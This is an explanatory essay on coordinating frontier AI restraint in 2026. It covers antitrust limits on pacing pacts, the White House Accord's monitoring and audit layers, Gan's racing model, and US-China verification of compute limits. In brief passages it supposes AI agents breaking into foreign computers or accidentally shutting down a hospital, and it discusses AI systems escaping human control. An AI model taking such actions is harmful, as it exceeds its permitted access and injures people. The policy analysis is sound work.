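Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the September essay within hours, though Miller (2026) says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they endorsed "variations" of the proposal. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised embedded evaluators, but did not commit OpenAI to any particular limit, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Mondaq reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could help.

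President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some smaller developers also opposed it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

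### Why a pact could be illegal

Amodei asked for a waiver because US competition law may forbid his second step. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

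A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight think any safety justification would be unlikely to save it if a court classified it that way. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public.

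Companies can more freely share safety research or information about cyberattacks. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some joint research and standard-setting milder antitrust treatment, but Holland & Knight says it would only partly protect a pacing agreement.

This may explain why the companies disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane may be right about talking, but agreeing on a date before which nobody trains a larger model is much riskier under antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid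 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Even if federal regulators promised not to sue the companies, private plaintiffs still could, and they can claim three times their losses. By October, some had already filed suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A secure exemption would therefore need an act of Congress.

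Companies could avoid the antitrust problem in two ways. If each slows down because it sees the other slowing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they may have made no agreement, and courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a violation. But if chief executives publicly urge each other to slow down, a plaintiff could quote them as evidence of an agreement. A law that limits everyone is safer, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it also binds those unwilling to cooperate.

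### The charge of moat digging

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said days after the September essay that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He called the strategy "moat digging", meaning that established companies were asking for barriers to keep newcomers out.

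How far he is right depends on the limit. Suppose the leading developers train with 10^27 FLOP and a newcomer with 10^26. If a law stops everyone from going above 10^27 for two years, the leaders have to wait and the newcomer can catch up. If the law instead lets every developer double its training compute once a year, the leaders will still have ten times the newcomer's compute after two years. A requirement with a large fixed cost, such as a permanent team of outside evaluators, would favour big companies under either rule unless the law exempted small ones.

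Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to let a legislature or an independent agency set the limit, and to be wary of letting the companies set it in private. It does not show that a limit is unnecessary, because companies that want less competition may also be right about the danger.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes:

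- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

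The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method, according to Business Standard. It also does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. The signatories said that turning the four layers into law might make sense over time, and that they would meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that even those meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

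On 3 December the administration and the companies set the first dates, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

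These dates leave four weeks to hire an auditor and then a month to prepare for the board's review. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. In January, most boards will probably be able to confirm that a team, a contract and a set of standards exist, but not that the controls work.

The Accord's auditors could still start well before 2028, when Illinois's law will require audits. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor, though the company might face a lawsuit for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

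The race argument has little force against the Accord, because the companies can carry out all four layers without delaying a model. That is probably why a president who rejects any slowdown could sign it. A recent economic model addresses, among other questions, whether audits without a speed limit can do much to reduce the danger.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers during a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI model automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

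A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

Slower research reduces the danger by letting safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but increases it by lengthening the time the world spends with AI systems that are not yet safe. The model adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives 75%.

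Suppose that a month's delay by all N developers would reduce the total hazard by V. If one developer delays alone, the reduction is only V/N, because its rivals remain as dangerous as before. That developer also loses in two ways. Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The developer accepts the delay only if

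V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. The full reduction V counts, and nobody's chance of winning changes, so the delay is worthwhile if

V ≥ r.

In Gan's main example there are three developers, r is 0.25% a month, π is 0.5 and κ is 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The racing developer requires

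3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

or 33 times the 0.25% that is enough under a common rule. At this hurdle, a racing developer refuses to wait a month even if the same delay by all three would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%.

### Racing, restraint and a common rule

Gan's model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
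|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the developers' joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing developers spend half their compute on research. Gan then uses the model to calculate what a common rule would change.

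Limiting research to 0.06% of a developer's compute still allows substantial research eventually, because the model assumes that every developer's total compute doubles every six months whatever the rule. After 69 months, total compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing developer used for research at the start. If a limit on research also led companies to buy fewer chips, the same share would delay them for much longer.

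In the model, the first 12 months of delay cut the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, and the next 39 months cut it by another 41. A legislature that would never accept a delay of more than four years could still reduce the risk considerably by accepting one year, if the model is roughly right about how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

Restraint by one developer does much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. Gan calculates that this achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. The rivals slow down a little because they are now so likely to win that they gain less by hurrying. With a smaller prize, though, a modest step back by one developer can make the others speed up.

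In this model a voluntary pact would fail. If all three developers adopted the 0.06% share, a further month of delay would be worth only 0.25% to the industry, below the 8.25% that a racing developer requires, so each would speed up again. But developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and cannot respond if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and their pacing holds without a law if the hazard is high enough. Which model fits better depends largely on how soon developers can see what their rivals are doing, so whether a voluntary pact could last may depend on embedded evaluators.

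### Safer development at full speed

Audits such as the Accord's might lead companies to spend more on safety without slowing down. If every developer raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to about 54%. But developers would also race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, because safer models make speed less risky.

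In another calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But racing developers respond by using 61% of their compute for research, so the chance falls only to 66% and they lose about a quarter of the improvement.

Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, which is almost true by definition, since the Accord sets no limit on speed. The figures are more favorable to the Accord's approach than this conclusion suggests, because raising safety spending fivefold at every developer would reduce the danger slightly more than a near-total halt to capability research at one of them. However, the Accord doesn't require any such increase, and companies could pass its audits without spending more on safety research.

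### If every developer published its findings

In this model, complete openness is as effective as a common rule. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, they all advance together, so extra research no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize.

The second effect is on how a developer weighs the danger. With separate research, a developer that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier, but its own models create only a third of the industry's hazard. With shared findings, its extra research has a third of its former effect on its own arrival date and a third of the effect on the shared hazard. Because the two fractions are equal, the developer weighs delay as the whole industry would and requires only 0.25% a month to accept it.

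This result holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that waits six months to publish has a six-month head start, which restores some of the incentive to race, as does anything it keeps secret. Releasing a model's weights is not enough, because they do not reveal all the methods used to train it or what the company has learned since. Companies that hesitate to show trade secrets even to an evaluator are unlikely to publish all of them.

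The danger in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out criminals or terrorists who use published findings. It also leaves out foreign developers, who would get the findings for free. A requirement to publish safety research would avoid most of these problems but would not remove the prize for being first.

### The number of developers

The number of competitors matters too. Gan varies it while giving each company the same compute as before and keeping the industry's total hazard the same at any given research share:

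| Developers | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

As the number of developers grows, each has more competitors to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard. Gan also tries a version in which every extra developer adds its own hazard. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still increases in every case from one developer to five.

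*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan, the paper finds that dividing the industry among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. The effect therefore has the same direction in both models, although newcomers bring their own compute in only one of them. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions, in which extra teams made a disaster less likely.

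This puts safety in conflict with ordinary competition policy. In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). In Gan's model, that rivalry drives the danger, and a merger that left two developers instead of three would reduce the danger more than restraint by one developer would. But the model omits prices, customers who could suffer from a merger, and the political power of a company that controls the most capable AI. A common rule could slow all three developers without giving any of them that power.

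### What the numbers rest on

Gan presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates of the real danger. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking the results.

The largest uncertainty is how dangerous racing is. If it leads to catastrophe 25% of the time instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing developer would then accept a month's delay only if it reduced the risk by at least 1.7%, which is seven times the reduction required under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the 75% case.

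The lower figure also changes which remedy cuts research more. At 75%, removing the advantage of being first would cut research to 0.33% of compute, while making each developer count all the hazard from its own models would cut it to 3.1%. At 25%, the first remedy would leave research at 5.2%, while the second would still cut it to 3.1%. Liability works somewhat like the second remedy, so the case for it is stronger if the danger is lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%, though these do not assume that developers race at full speed.

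Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. In the main example, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Gan derives this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety researchers learned nothing, waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even developers under a common rule would choose not to slow down. A critic who thinks researchers can learn about the risks of advanced models only by building them would therefore reject the result.

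The common rule would also maximise the companies' own profits. A government would have to count both the deaths a catastrophe could cause and the medicines and other benefits that a delay would postpone.

Finally, the rule in this model binds every developer that matters, which no American law can do. Even in the version where the rule delays arrival by only 12 months, the delay is longer than the four to seven months by which two Chinese models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks in July 2026.

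## Restraint between states: the United States and China

A limit on every developer that matters would need the Chinese government's consent. Many American officials and executives think slowing down without that consent would give China the lead. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither had agreed to limit its country's models.

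### The case against slowing down

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, opposes the race argument and collects examples of it. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Even Amodei, who now wants to pace frontier development, told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

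Defence analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy go further, arguing that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, and that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage" (NIPP, 2026). On this view, China could use even a mutual slowdown to catch up.

Whether a limit on both countries shrinks the leader's advantage depends on the kind of limit. As with companies, a fixed cap on training compute lets the side that is behind catch up. If both sides instead halve their speed, a four-month lead takes eight months to close, so the leader loses no ground.

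The argument combines four claims, and its conclusion needs all of them:

- China is racing for the same goal.
- China would not slow down if the United States did.
- The leader gains a decisive advantage.
- Regulation costs the United States its lead.

### What China is aiming for

China's leaders want to be strong in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called it "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites a 2026 threat assessment for the claim that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The article adds that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and drawing civilian AI companies into military modernisation.

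But a country can become the most influential AI power without building superintelligence first, for instance by supplying cheap models and putting AI into factories. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan said that China was "pursuing a different approach to AI". Abiri cites figures consistent with this, which put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. But these figures exclude government money, and China may be spending less because it cannot buy enough chips.

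The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is pushing to use AI widely in its economy and armed forces. An American limit on only the largest training runs would put the United States at little disadvantage in a competition to use AI in factories and drones. The disadvantage would be greater if Beijing decided to pursue superintelligence after seeing what the largest models could do.

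### What China already requires

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, though American opponents of regulation sometimes describe Chinese developers as unregulated. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must file its algorithm with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The service must also reflect "core socialist values". Regulators dropped two stricter provisions from the draft, a general licensing requirement and a requirement that outputs be accurate.

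These rules have delayed products. Abiri cites a report that Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. Most leading models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 aimed at harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before the rules began.

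Both sets of rules concern services that people use and don't limit the compute a developer may use for training. A Chinese company can train a very large model and use it internally without offering it to the public. The 2023 assessment also isn't equivalent to the British and American tests for dangerous capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that many agencies in Beijing have an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

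The rules show that Beijing will delay its own companies' products for something it cares about, in this case control over what the public reads, but not that it would do so to prevent a loss of control over AI.

### Whether China would reciprocate

At a meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump also called for care in managing AI's "bad elements", according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine.

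Xi's words committed him to very little, because he could be sure that Trump would not propose a binding limit. China has also resisted such limits. Abiri notes that it officially endorses general principles for global AI governance but warns against any framework that might restrain Chinese progress.

The claim that China would refuse a reciprocal limit remains untested. Lawfare describes a fear on both sides that slowing down could mean losing out. That fear fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, and no one can tell from public statements which of the two applies.

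### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main reply to the race argument is that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models in a public ranking based on users' votes. The American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

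He argues that a country that drops its safety rules to gain a few months would soon lose that lead, because training and running a model of a given ability become cheaper every year, developers publish many models openly, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. The danger would remain. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country that does this makes all of them less safe.

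The test scores overstate how far China has caught up. When two models both approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder tasks. American models still led by some months on cyber tasks in July 2026, but that lead is short enough for Abiri's argument to hold, because the argument concerns how long an advantage lasts.

A stronger objection is that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more. Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of a Chinese rival when it automates its research and speeds it up fivefold. In the four months the rival needs to reach the same point, the American developer makes as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. Abiri's figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they cannot rule this out.

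US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also defends the US lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even a short lead lets defenders use the better model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

The fast spread of capabilities also weakens the case for restraint by one country. If China can reproduce an American model within months, it may soon build a model that the United States has decided not to build, though this would take longer without an American model to copy.

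### What regulation costs, and what speed risks

Abiri also disputes that regulation slows innovation much. After American reforms that began in 1992, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. He argues that fixed deadlines, clear standards and adequate funding let companies plan, and that a predictable review can be faster in practice than sporadic enforcement.

The comparison also supports his opponents' case, because ten months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. His other examples have less to do with frontier models. They include a British programme for testing new financial products, electric cars in California, and IBM's own figures on how quickly it clears data for use. He accepts that bad regulation can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

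He argues strongly against abolishing safety rules, but his argument gives little support to a long pause. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting model weights reduce the danger without delaying a model much. A licence that took ten months to get would need a different argument, either that the danger justified losing the lead or that China would wait too.

On the danger, Abiri argues that speed without safeguards makes a country less secure even if it stays ahead. In the near term he expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Being first would not protect the United States from losing control of its own system. Supporters of racing can reply that a Chinese system might be just as hard to control, and that American restraint alone would not reduce that risk. Both concerns are reasons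 for an agreement, if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Suppose the two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each country is using its declared computers as it says, and that it has no large undeclared ones.

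For the first part, each developer would declare its training runs. An inspector could measure a data centre's power use and compare it with those declarations. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the computing that the power readings implied, the developer would have to explain the other 30%. The inspector could also rerun small pieces of a declared training run to check whether the results matched.

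The developer would not want to hand over its model for these checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest running them on a small cluster whose security both countries have confirmed. The cluster would take in the model and code and output little more than a pass or a fail.

The main methods differ in what they can detect and in how soon countries could use them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
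|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, from factory to data centre | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible, since few companies make the chips |
| Satellite images | Large buildings with heavy cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | In use now, without the other country's permission |
| Inspectors on site | Missing chips and tampering | Undeclared sites | Possible now if the country allows access |
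| Power sensors and devices that read traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the declarations | Computing disguised as permitted work | Needs research and trials |
| Reporting built into chips | What each chip has run | Older chips and chips that someone has hacked | Some features exist but aren't secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Secrets kept by loyal or frightened staff | Available now, but nobody knows how well they work |

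Baker and colleagues add another layer, national intelligence services, which can spy without the other country's consent. If six methods worked independently and each had an even chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. In practice the methods can fail together, because a small, loyal team at a secret site could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

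*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that inspections of data centres can often replace them. Verification would then depend mainly on whether Washington and Beijing let each other's inspectors in.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Finding undeclared computers is the harder part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete public knowledge is. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a company that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres gave locations for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. Governments would do better, because an agreement would require declarations and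 intelligence agencies have other sources.

Satellites can reliably find an unconcealed site with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

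Whether that is good enough depends on the limit a treaty sets on training compute. Some proposed treaties would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit if its H100s ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

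| Hidden H100s | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost impossible from outside | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Likely, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely, though concealment may work | 7 hours | 290 days |

At the higher limit, only a very large site could exceed it in a useful time. At the lower one, a container of chips could do so in less than a year, so the treaty would depend on tracking nearly every chip. The limit has to fall as training methods improve, which makes compliance harder to check each year. Because no agreement could keep an old capability out of reach indefinitely, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while countries prepare their defences.

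NIPP objects to the whole approach. It argues that treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count compute and chip factories, so the objection is stronger against a treaty that tries to limit what AI can do than against one that limits large training runs.

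### What the 1963 test ban left out

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the atmosphere, but in the early 1960s scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could have visited suspicious sites, but they might also have spied.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts how the two governments argued over the number of visits. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding. They could not agree, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where both countries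 went on testing.

An AI agreement could make the same compromise by limiting only the largest training runs. A run on 100,000 chips is like an atmospheric test, since outsiders have a good chance of noticing the site. Small hidden clusters, research into more efficient methods and the compute that a finished model uses to reason are more like underground tests, which are harder to detect. Developers would then work harder to get better results from smaller runs, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and the limit would gradually cover less of the AI development that matters.

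The two cases differ in how much a state could gain by cheating. One secret nuclear test in the atmosphere would not have won the Cold War, but a state that secretly trained a much more capable model might gain a large advantage before its rival could respond. Inspectors would therefore have to find a forbidden training run before it finished. Monthly checks would have time to find a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, but the same run on a million H100s would take 29 days and could fall between two checks.

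Daley also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Data that reveal a forbidden training run can also reveal how a laboratory works, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for war. A government that fears this will share less, its rival will become more suspicious, and opponents of the treaty will demand more access. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and he wants joint trials to begin before the two governments harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades on such trials for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is far too long for AI.

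He considers a more modest agreement, under which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This would appeal to both sides if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that expected to win outright would want to keep its progress secret. If Abiri is right that leads soon disappear, the United States has more reason to accept such an agreement than supporters of the race argument think.

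### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain a rival without a treaty. If a state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. They might start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

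The two-developer game shows how likely sabotage would have to be. In its first version, a developer gets 64 by racing alone and 47.5 if both hold back, so it races. Suppose sabotage would leave the racer with 16, the payoff of a developer that falls behind. Racing alone is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is above

(64 − 47.5) ÷ (64 − 16) ≈ 34%.

Critics doubt that a threat like this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is obvious, whereas AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden, so a state might strike too early or notice too late. The target could keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume training after an attack. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, which makes the threat hard to believe. A racer that expects its rival to be too afraid to act may put the chance of sabotage well below 34%.

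Supporters answer that states can already attack each other's AI projects, so it is safer to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities. This could make a mistake less likely, but sabotage would still depend on detecting what a rival was doing, as much as a treaty would.

Deterrence can also work alongside a treaty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, and cyber and physical attacks as possible responses to a serious violation, though they would prefer deterrents that nobody has to use. A country might worry that declaring its data centres would give an enemy a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

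### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors". According to Asia Society, Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

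In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

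The White House gave no starting date for the channel in the September announcement and did not define which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

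Without a prompt warning of this kind, Beijing might think it was under attack if an American company's agents accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital. But Washington would have to know about the accident first. Triolo says that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and Congress has not passed the bills that would create a federal duty to report.

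Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because satellite images and chip records would not show whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

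Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as the relationship can support for now. He told a panel that China is still close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel would not help detect a secret training run, since a cheating country would not report itself. Exchanging test methods could be more useful for a later agreement. If the two countries wanted to stop training whenever a model showed a dangerous skill, they would first need a test for that skill that both trusted, and China would need an institution with the authority to run it.
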